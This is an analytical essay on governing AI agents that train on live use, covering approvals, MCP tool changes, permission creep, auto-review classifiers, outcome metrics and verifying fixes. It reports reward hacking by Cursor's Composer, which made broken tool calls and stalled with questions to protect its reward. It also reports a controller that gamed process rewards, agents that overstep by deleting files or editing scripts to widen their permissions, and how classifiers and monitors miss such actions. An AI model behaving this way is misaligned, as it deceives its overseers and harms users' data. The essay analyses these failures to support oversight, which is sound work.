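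Pressure to meet a release date can also make an approval procedure meaningless. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the July attack. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees say no additional security followed. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. If the account is accurate, the employees could warn executives but had no power to delay the tests.

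OpenAI would address the competitive disadvantage of waiting by having every developer wait at the same points. On 30 November it proposed common limits, under which developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. It would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would approve a range in advance for a whole industry, but as with a plan for one loop, the measure may miss the change that matters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity. RL on an agent's sessions could plausibly do the same, so a model might become much better at breaking into computers while staying within the limit.

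InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal also leaves enforcement open, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its private code. However, a developer can sometimes delay training without a common rule. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any safety incidents.

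Waiting probably does much less harm for a product like Composer. A one-day hold means about five fewer updates, and the two measures of user response in Cursor's A/B test improved by only around 2% to 3% over an undisclosed number of updates. Users would hardly notice a one-day delay in such gains. The larger drawback is that training must also pause, to avoid learning from stale sessions, but it can resume from the same point.

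An urgent fix is the hardest case for any approval rule because customers are left with a faulty model during the review. Rollback usually solves this, since the engineer on call can restore the last good version at once and reviewers can take the time they need over its replacement. If every stored version has the same fault, the operator has to switch off the affected feature or release the fix with less testing than usual. Whoever makes that choice should sign a waiver that expires within a day.

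## Who approves a change to tools and permissions

Restoring an older checkpoint does not fix a fault that came from a tool. The harness puts a description of every available tool into the model's input, so a new description can change the model's choices while the weights stay the same. If an engineer rewrites "permanently deletes a folder" as "frees disk space", the model will probably use that tool for more requests. Credentials and network access change the effects of those choices. A command that fails with a read-only database password can empty a table with an administrator's password, and a script that uploads a file will fail until the sandbox has a network connection.

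*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tool changes affect performance. A language model updated the tools of 123 servers in ways that developers commonly do, and 12 agent models then attempted the same tasks with the old and new tools. GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. The updates were simulated because many old versions of real tools no longer ran. In the published histories of 515 real servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%.

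Tools can also do more than they used to. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools. In that analysis, tools that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### One change, from request to use

Suppose the company in the invoice case wants to replace its agent's delete command with a safer tool that moves files to a recovery folder for 30 days. An engineer writes a definition of the new tool and labels it version 2.0. The definition contains the description the model reads, the arguments the tool accepts, the program it runs, the permissions of the program's credential, and the network addresses the program may contact. A build service computes a hash of the whole definition and signs the hash. If the hash left out the description or the program, somebody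 could change that part unnoticed.

A second engineer tests the tool together with the model. For example, they could run 200 clean-up tasks with a folder of invoices among the temporary files, and check that the invoices are still there at the end. In a loop, these tests must also become part of the suite that every new checkpoint has to pass.

The approval records the hash, the approver and the scope. Here, the tool may access only temporary folders, move at most 100 files per call, and run only in live sessions. The approval expires after 30 days, so somebody then has to decide whether the agent still needs the tool.

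At each call, the tool gateway checks that the hash matches the approved one, that the approval is still valid, and that the arguments are within scope. If the agent asks to move 400 files, the gateway refuses and logs the refusal. After a permitted call, the gateway inspects the folders itself and records which files moved and the approval number.

### Tools that somebody else can change

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A supplier provides an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the arguments it accepts. The client, which is part of the agent's harness, shows this list to the model and passes the model's calls to the server. After a user approves a tool, the supplier can change it in the next release,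 and the server can announce a new list during a session.

*ETDI* (2025) explains that clients often tie a user's approval to the tool's name and don't recheck the full definition at each call, so users typically aren't asked again when a tool changes. A supplier could therefore win approval for a harmless tool and later replace it with a harmful one, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including hidden instructions in a new description, a back door in the code, and a series of changes too small to raise an alarm.

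*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared all the versions in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

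The rate looks lower when researchers count every server. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% changed their description text. About three quarters of servers did not change at all. Past changes were also a poor guide to where to look. Re-checking the 5% of servers that had changed most would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry.

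Both studies measured registry entries, which do not contain the tools' definitions. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined the definitions by installing 604 releases of 39 public servers. One of these servers, Desktop Commander, lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a developer would call the change compatible, but a safety rule written for one shell may not work in another.

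Ameur and colleagues found 580 compatible changes. Of these, 412 allowed something the old schema had ruled out, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. The changes came disproportionately from a few servers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Of the eight clients, developer kits and scanners the researchers examined, six did not ask for approval again when an approved tool's schema widened. The documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, did not make clear whether they do.

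Asking for approval again after every change to a tool's definition would have required 2,004 new approvals across these releases. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when the new schema might allow something the old one did not, which would have required 645. In their prototype, checking each call against the approved schema added about half a millisecond. However, their rule ignores changes to descriptions, which can also influence the model, so an operator who uses it should review new descriptions separately.

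A tool's behaviour can change without any change to its definition. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that replayed recorded calls for up to 77 days and found seven tools whose answers had changed while the recorded server versions stayed the same. Two of them reported weather and air quality, so their answers would be expected to change. The automatic check refused only three of the seven.

An operator can avoid most of these surprises by running its own copy of a supplier's program and fixing the versions of everything the program depends on. If the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the operator can't do this and has to rely on narrow credentials, replayed tests and its own record of the tool's effects. When the agent's sessions are used for training, logging the hash of each tool's definition also helps the operator keep sessions with a faulty tool out of the training data.

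### Whether the answer controls the action

A permission is a standing rule that lets an agent use a tool in a certain way, such as to move files out of temporary folders. An approval covers one call with particular arguments, such as moving these 40 files now. An agent may have permission to use a tool and still need approval for each call. A button marked "always allow" turns one approval into a standing permission, and users often don't notice how much that permission covers.

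An approval or rejection is useless if the software loses or ignores it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's decision controls what happens. They required that a rejected action have no effect, and that an approved action finish within a set number of turns if it was still possible and its conditions still held. An agent that did nothing would meet the first requirement, so they tested both using pairs of runs that started with the same records and the same proposed action. The person approved the action in one run and rejected it in the other. The researchers judged the outcome from the resulting data and requests to outside services, not from what the agent said it had done.

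The tests covered three layers. The model has to request the approved action, and the harness has to pause and resume the work correctly. The workflow, a fixed sequence of steps that a company builds around the model, has to follow the answer.

| Layer | Test | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 300 pairs, 100 for each of three models | 7 approved actions unfinished (2.3%); no rejected action took effect |
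| Model | 3,300 separate episodes, all with approval | 68 unfinished (2.1%) |
| Harness: CrewAI | Resuming after a pause, with 672 approvals and 672 rejections | 336 approved actions unfinished (50%); no rejected action took effect |
| Harness: Google ADK | Approving two parallel requests in one reply, 9 trials | One of the two actions lost in all 9 |
| Harness: Agno | Changing the conditions after approval, 12 trials | The invalid transfer went through in all 12 |
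| Harness: Agno | Withdrawing the approval, 12 trials | The withdrawn transfer went through in all 12 |
| Workflow: n8n | 59 public workflows | 4 carried out the rejected action (6.8%) |

The models were GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, using the tools of a simulated shop. In one failure, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one of two approved items and then asked again about the other. At least one of the seven unfinished cases was not a mistake, because the model had found a price difference and sensibly asked the customer to confirm.

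The 3,300 episodes tested whether different prompts help. Restating the exact approved action raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 across 30 tasks, but the gain came from only three tasks and could be due to chance. The same wording did not help Claude Haiku 5.5. Because these episodes contained only approvals, they do not show whether rejected actions stay blocked.

The harness failures are more worrying for an auditor. CrewAI saved the person's approval but, after certain kinds of pause, did not put the approved step back in its queue, so the log would contain a valid approval for work that never happened. After the researchers repaired the queue, all 672 approved actions finished.

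Three of the four faulty workflows never checked the approver's answer. After a rejection, one still sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" in the status field. An auditor who only checked that each workflow contained an approval step would have passed all four.

These rates do not predict how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble and repeated many of them, so the 672 CrewAI approvals came from only 42 proposed actions. They selected workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, and all the effects took place in copies or in services they had intercepted. The record on rejections was perfect, but with 100 cases per model the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The harness faults are reproducible,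 though, and an operator can run the same tests on its own software.

### Approving an effect

The Agno trials show why an approval has to cover more than the request. A person approved a bank transfer on condition that a set reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then went through, so the transfer would now break that condition. A gateway that only compared the request with the approved one would not detect the problem, so it also has to check the conditions again just before the transfer. Approval to empty a folder should also include the list of files the person saw, because somebody may have saved an invoice there since.

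An action's effect can also depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

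Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 32.5% when they also had the user's instructions and a complete log. When the screen gave the same facts but stated the combined effect, they approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The further gain from stating the effect is uncertain, since after adjustment the data are compatible with a change between 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals and 3.8 points more. The median decision also took 33 seconds instead of 16, which adds up if an agent asks a hundred times a day.

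### When people approve hundreds of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than a single command.

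Better evidence comes from an experiment in the same post, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. In a small separate study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

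Approval prompts are part of the reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

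One alternative is to limit what the agent can do and ask for approval only when an action would exceed the limit. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. However, a badly configured sandbox protects nothing, and each new tool or network connection needs more configuration. Permissions can also be limited to a defined scope, such as one folder. Users of the system in *Options, Not Clicks* granted such permissions 3.5 times as often as users of ordinary prompts.

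Another option is to approve actions in batches, usually as a plan. People seem to give plans more attention, but a plan may omit the effect that matters, and the agent may not follow it. The harness also has to carry out every part of the batch, which Google's ADK failed to do.

The third alternative is automatic review, which Anthropic made the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. A second model, the classifier, judges the riskier tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers.

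Real cases are harder for the classifier. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite shared history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios.

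Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This division of work seems right because if limits and automatic review can handle 295 of an agent's 300 daily requests, a person has time to examine the other five.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Operators may let an agent run any command during training because they can delete the sandbox afterwards. If engineers later copy the same settings into the live harness, the agent can run any command on a customer's computer. A credential created for an evaluation can also remain valid after the evaluation if nobody revokes it.

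Claude Code has a similar problem when users change modes. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. Such rules would let commands bypass the classifier, so when automatic review is on, Claude Code sets aside the broadest rules and keeps the narrow ones. Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules is incomplete. The operator of a loop would do better to start live service with no inherited permissions and add only those it has approved for live use. Training, evaluation and live service should have separate credentials, and those for a training run should expire when the run ends.

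Approvals can also affect the model if it is trained on them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they are a poor basis for predicting what users want to permit. If each approval counted as a reward, users who approve 97% of prompts would teach the model that nearly every request is welcome. Rewarding the model for passing automatic review is also risky, because it might learn to phrase dangerous commands in ways the classifier misses. Operators should keep both kinds of decision in the audit trail, but should not use them as rewards without checking a sample for quality.

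An agent that can edit its own tools or instructions can widen its permissions without asking. For example, if it may edit a project's files and run the project's build script, it can edit the script to run any command that its account allows. Claude Code's classifier is instructed to examine the contents of a script that the agent has written before letting it run, and to block changes to the agent's permission settings. But ordinary edits inside a project do not go through the classifier, because users can review them later in the version history. That review may come too late if the edited file contains instructions for the agent, since the next session will follow them and the record of that session may help train the next checkpoint.

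The operator should store instructions, tool definitions and permission settings where the agent's account cannot write, and have the harness load only signed versions. The agent can still propose a better instruction, but the change should take effect only in a later session, after the product owner and a tester approve it.

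## Why speed and volume do not show that a system works

An approval shows who allowed a change to an agent, but someone also has to find out whether the change improved the agent. The easiest numbers to collect are measures of throughput, the amount of work processed in a given time. The operator of a train, serve and act loop can easily see tokens and rollouts per hour, processor utilization, response times, the number of checkpoints released, and the number of tasks the agent closed.

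The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Reflection's system processed more than 80 million rollouts in twelve production jobs, using up to 1,920 graphics processors for training and 8,576 for running the model. These figures show that the sandboxes, model servers and trainer worked together at a scale where many systems would fail, and an outsider can use them to make a rough estimate of the cost. But they do not show how many rollouts solved their task, or even how many the model learned from. For example, after a serious failure, a job restarts from a saved checkpoint and may discard the work done since then.

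Throughput figures can also mislead the engineers who use them. When Reflection's engineers sent more simultaneous requests than the servers could handle, each request took longer and total output did not grow. The servers reused earlier processing for more than 94% of their input, but the total volume was so large that, for much of the run, the remaining new input still exceeded the text the model generated. At high volume, even a low error rate can produce many errors.

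Reflection measured Beam's behaviour separately. In safety tests, the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures are needed because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

High throughput is still useful. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI told Sequoia Capital that training on slightly stale rollouts may reduce learning by a few percent, but waiting for fresh ones would leave half the processors idle. The faster system therefore learns more on the same hardware, but if the reward is wrong, it also learns the wrong behavior faster.

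### Two studies of programmers' output

Two large studies of programmers who use AI tools compared the volume of the programmers' work with what later happened to it. Neither involved a model that learns from its users, but both counted the kind of work a coding agent produces.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it puts the change into effect. Among the 564 developers with enough data to analyse, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline.

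Some of that rise would have happened anyway. To isolate the tools' effect, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The study did not assign the tools at random, and other methods gave smaller effects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

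The merge rate became a weaker sign of quality as people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. The share that got merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly, though people can undo only the faults they notice. Over the same period, the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because total volume had grown to 3.1 times the baseline, roughly nine times as many changes went without human review.

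At the same level of use, bug fixes rose to 2.6 times the baseline, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. He et al. could not determine whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI. Measuring progress by merged pull requests counts both kinds of fix, so a developer who introduces a fault and repairs it a week later gets credit for two pull requests.

The study is good evidence that these developers produced more code without a sudden drop in quality. It has no data on whether the company's customers were better off, and its quality measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had an unlimited budget for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

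In other projects too, a merged pull request is weak evidence that anyone reviewed it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and found that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points. It disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written pull requests.

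Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work through to its release and use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been, adding up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

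| What is counted | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could truthfully claim any of these numbers as its gain from AI. Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, and the release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot release software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review, combine and publish the code. If those people work no faster, there is a limit to how much final output can rise, however much code is written.

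The extra releases do not seem to have found many users. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that people did not even get apps that suited them better, which goes a little too far. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose by that much, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would still grow from 8,400 to 11,200.

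Downloads measure benefit better than commits do, but they are still a crude measure. A good app may get few downloads because the store is crowded, and a popular app may leak its users' data. The study also covers only public projects and app stores, so it misses software that companies write for their own use, where an agent might save a great deal of work.

### What Cursor's test results measure

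Cursor's published results for Composer come from an A/B test with live users, which is a better design than comparing one month with the next. The three results that Jackson and colleagues report measure different things, and each could improve without benefiting the user.

| Result | Change | Kind of measure | How it could improve without a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency, the wait for a response | −10.3% | Speed | The agent checks its work less |
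| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% | Proxy | The agent avoids difficult edits, or nobody notices the faults |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Proxy | Unhappy users leave without complaining |

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the outcome one wants to know about. The outcome here is whether the software did what the user needed and harmed nobody, and none of the three figures measures it directly.

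The results are also hard to judge because Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting levels, the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error. It is also unclear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of sessions led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would reduce this to 9.69%, or one fewer such message in about 320 sessions. An improvement of that size could be real and worth having for a popular product. But the post has no figures on security defects, unauthorised actions or damage discovered later, so these could have become more common.

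### How Composer learned to avoid bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the two user measures in their test were also used as rewards. This matters because Composer had already learned to increase its reward without doing better work.

Composer learned to make broken tool calls because Cursor left those calls out of the training data. On a hard task, a genuine attempt usually failed and earned a negative reward, so training made such attempts less likely. A broken call earned no negative reward because it never reached the trainer. As genuine attempts became rarer, broken calls replaced them on tasks that Composer would probably have failed. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the mechanism doesn't require intention. They fixed the problem by including broken calls in training as negative examples.

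Discarding failures can also inflate the operator's measured success rate. Suppose an agent completes 720 of 800 easy tasks and 40 of 200 hard ones, for a success rate of 76%. It then learns to end half of the hard tasks with a broken call and completes only 20 of the other 100. Users now get 740 finished tasks instead of 760. But if the operator leaves out the 100 sessions with broken calls, the success rate rises to 740/900, or 82%.

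The clarifying questions that Composer asked to put off risky edits had a similar cause. Because of a quirk in the reward function, asking another question never lowered the model's reward on balance, so the rate of editing would have kept falling if Cursor had not changed the function.

During such a decline, the share of edits that stay in the codebase could well rise, because the agent no longer makes the edits that users are most likely to undo. An operator who watched only that share would see an improvement.

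### Why a reward stops being independent evidence

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a score M is the sum of the true quality of the work, Q, and everything else that affects the score, E:

M = Q + E

When nobody is trying to raise a score, the factors other than quality that affect it are mostly chance, so a higher score is a fair sign of better work. Training an agent on the score strengthens whatever raises it, whether or not that improves quality. If the agent can protect its score more easily by asking a question than by writing a difficult edit correctly, much of the gain will come from asking questions. A high score after training therefore doesn't prove that quality improved, only that the training succeeded in raising the score.

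*Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a Stanford student project by Wheeler and Lofwall, reports an extreme case. They trained a tiny controller to choose the next step for a coding model whose own weights stayed fixed, and they also rewarded it for intermediate steps. The controller learned to run tests in 31% of its actions instead of 8%, and to choose to finish in 4% instead of 19%. Its success rate on programming problems kept out of training fell to zero in all five repetitions. The set-up was artificial, but it shows why an operator needs a separate test of success, because someone who saw only the frequent testing might have thought the agent was becoming more careful.

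A second check on the reward can help, but it becomes part of the reward. Where Reflection enabled such a check in Beam's training, a separate judge model reviewed rollouts that had passed the automatic checks and could reject them. In the strictest setting, a rollout also failed if the judge did not respond after several tries. The judge makes cheating harder, but the model also learns to satisfy it, so the judge's approval is weak evidence of quality afterwards.

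Selecting checkpoints with a release test creates a milder form of the same pressure. If an operator releases only checkpoints that do well on a test, some of them will be good only at that test or will have passed by luck. An operator that releases several checkpoints a day therefore needs at least one measure that neither the trainer nor the release gate uses.

### What users can and cannot notice

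Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, because the model can exploit any weakness in the whole product. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, and that each attempt serves as a bug report, because real users want their work done and will object. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

Live use does provide some evidence of whether a system works. Cursor's Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and tries tricks there that it would not use in production. Live sessions avoid this problem. Users will also soon tire of an agent that keeps asking questions or fails to run its tools.

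However, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, and both of their cases arose because the reward did not. The argument also applies only to harm that users notice in time. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In the invoice case, the customer asked for disk space and got it, so the reaction within that hour would probably have been positive. Training would then have made deleting folders more likely, and the complaint would have arrived ten days and 48 checkpoints later.

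Some harm never reaches the user. An agent may write a login page that works for the user but lets an attacker in without a password. The user keeps the code, so it counts as an edit that persisted. An agent may also write a script that overloads another company's server, while the user gets the data they wanted and has no reason to complain. Adding more users will not correct a reward based on these signals, because they will all be satisfied for the same reason.

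On longer tasks, users will judge the finished result instead of each edit. This should expose more of the faults that are visible when the work is done, but it won't expose a security hole that nobody notices until months later.

### When the slower agent is worth more

Suppose agent A completes 1,000 tasks a day, and 4% of them contain an error that nobody notices at the time. Agent B completes 700 tasks a day, and 0.5% contain such an error. Measured by throughput alone, A is 43% better, but it completes 40 tasks a day with unnoticed errors, compared with an average of 3.5 for B.

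Let a correct task be worth 1 and an undetected error cost c. Agent A does 960 tasks correctly and makes 40 errors, while B does 696.5 correctly and makes 3.5 errors on average. Their daily values are:

A = 960 − 40c

B = 696.5 − 3.5c

If each error subtracts 20 units of value, A produces 960 − 800 = 160 units a day and B produces 696.5 − 70 = 626.5. A is faster but produces about a quarter as much value as B.

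| Cost of an undetected error | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 920 | 693 |
| 5 | 760 | 679 |
| 10 | 560 | 661.5 |
| 20 | 160 | 626.5 |
| 50 | −1,040 | 521.5 |

The two agents are equally useful when 263.5 = 36.5c, which means an error costs about 7.2 times the value of a correct task. Below that, A is the better choice. Errors could plausibly fall below that level in rough prototypes that will be thrown away next week, where an error wastes little more than the time needed to redo the work. In a program that pays suppliers, one error could easily cost more than 50 correct tasks are worth, and then A does more harm than good. The same company might sensibly use both agents for different work.

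Review can make the faster agent, A, worth more than B if the review costs little enough. Suppose reviewers examine all of A's tasks and catch 30 of the 40 errors, and a caught error adds no value but does no damage. If each remaining error subtracts 20, A's value rises to 960 − 200 = 760, before paying the reviewers. A is then worth more than B only if review costs less than 133.5 a day, or about 13% of a task's value for each task reviewed. Careful review at that price may be hard to find. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer had already doubled.

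### A short set of outcome measures

Unlike in this example, the operator of a real agent doesn't know its error rates. Finding them takes deliberate checking and time, because some errors appear only weeks after the work is done. An error count also means little without the number of cases that could have gone wrong. The following five measures would cover most of what is missing from the results above.

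| Measure | What to count | Denominator | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | Tasks that pass a check of the finished result, made by someone or something other than the agent | All tasks given to the agent, including those it abandoned | Hours to days |
| Undetected error | Faults found by experts in work that users had accepted | Accepted tasks that the experts inspected, chosen at random | About 30 days |
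| Unauthorised action | Actions outside the agent's permission, with blocked attempts counted separately | All attempted actions covered by a permission rule | A day for those the gateway detects, longer for the rest |
| Reversal | Changes that somebody later undid or had to repair | All changes put to use in the same week | 7, 14 and 90 days |
| Harm to third parties | Confirmed damage to people or systems other than the customer's | Sessions that could affect outsiders, such as by sending email | Months, with a way for outsiders to report it |

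Cursor's broken tool calls are the reason the first denominator should include abandoned tasks. An agent that asks a question should get the chance to finish after the answer, but the task still counts if the agent never finishes it. The experts who look for undetected errors should check some tasks chosen at random and others from riskier kinds of work, and report the two groups separately. If they checked only the tasks that users had complained about, they would miss the errors this measure is meant to find.

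He and colleagues checked for follow-up fixes after 7 and 14 days. A longer period catches more faults, but the denominator then has to be the number of changes tracked over that period. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in March and undoes four of them in April, when it merges another 200. Dividing April's reversals by April's changes gives 2%, although 4% of the March changes failed. He and colleagues warn that rapid growth dilutes their revert figures in this way. Assigning each reversal to the week of the original change avoids the problem.

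At Composer's pace, 30 days of work can come from 144 different models, so these delays mean the operator can't wait for an inspection before each release. The operator can still use the result when the loop's approval is up for renewal, and can use the checkpoint hash in each trace to find out whether a fault began with a certain release. Even a month of sessions may contain only one or two known cases of harm to third parties. The operator should then publish the number of cases as well as the rate, and investigate each case.

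An operator will want to train on these measures because they are better than the old reward, and training on some of the results is reasonable. But the operator should keep another random sample of tasks away from the trainer and everyone who adjusts the reward. Without that sample, the operator will soon be unable to tell whether the agent does its work well or has only learned to pass inspections.

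## How to test whether a safeguard or a correction works

Suppose the company in the invoice case traces the deletion to its reward code, which gave the agent a higher score for freeing more disk space. An engineer corrects the code, the next checkpoint passes its release tests, and nobody complains for a week. The company still doesn't know whether the correction worked. The original customer took ten days to notice the missing folder, so the company would expect a week without complaints even if the agent were still deleting invoices.

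*CAPA for Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026) describes corrective and preventive action (CAPA), a formal procedure in which a device maker identifies a quality problem, investigates its root cause, introduces a fix and verifies that the fix works. The last step, which quality managers call verification of effectiveness, should show that the problem has not returned after enough time for it to do so, and that the fix broke nothing else. For example, a fix that made an agent refuse to delete any file would fail this check because it would block legitimate deletions as well as wrongful ones.

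The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* took effect on 2 February 2026 and made the international standard ISO 13485:2016 part of the US rules for medical device makers. Clause 8.5 of the standard covers corrective action. The rules do not apply to coding agents, but their enforcement shows how a firm can fail to check properly whether a correction worked. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Warning Letter Trends* describes a letter to Beta Bionics, which had tested a correction on employees instead of the people who use its devices. The firm had also made its complaint rate look lower by inflating the number of opportunities for a complaint. Another firm, Medline, exceeded its own complaint threshold for three quarters in a row. Its procedure required it to return to an earlier stage of the investigation, but it took no action.

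The operator of an agent could easily make the same mistakes. Engineers who test the correction might ask the agent to "delete only temporary files", while customers ask it to "free up some space". Twelve wrongful deletions are a rate of 0.3% if the operator counts only the 4,000 clean-up sessions, but 0.0006% if it counts all two million sessions of every kind. Before releasing the corrected model, the company should write down which sessions it will count, when it will count them, and at what rate it will reopen the investigation.

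### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the problem when it works as described. Operating effectiveness means that the control worked as described throughout a stated period.

If a rule requires a person to approve any deletion of more than 100 files, an auditor could check whether it operated over the last 90 days by getting a list of large deletions from the file service and looking for an approval before each one. If the list contains 400 deletions and 392 have an approval, the rule failed in 2% of cases, which a demonstration on the day of the audit would not have shown.

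Short interruptions matter more in a loop. A monitor that stopped for six hours in 90 days was running 99.7% of the time, but if a new checkpoint is released every five hours, one could enter and leave service while the monitor is down. The operator should therefore record when each safeguard was running and which checkpoints it covered.

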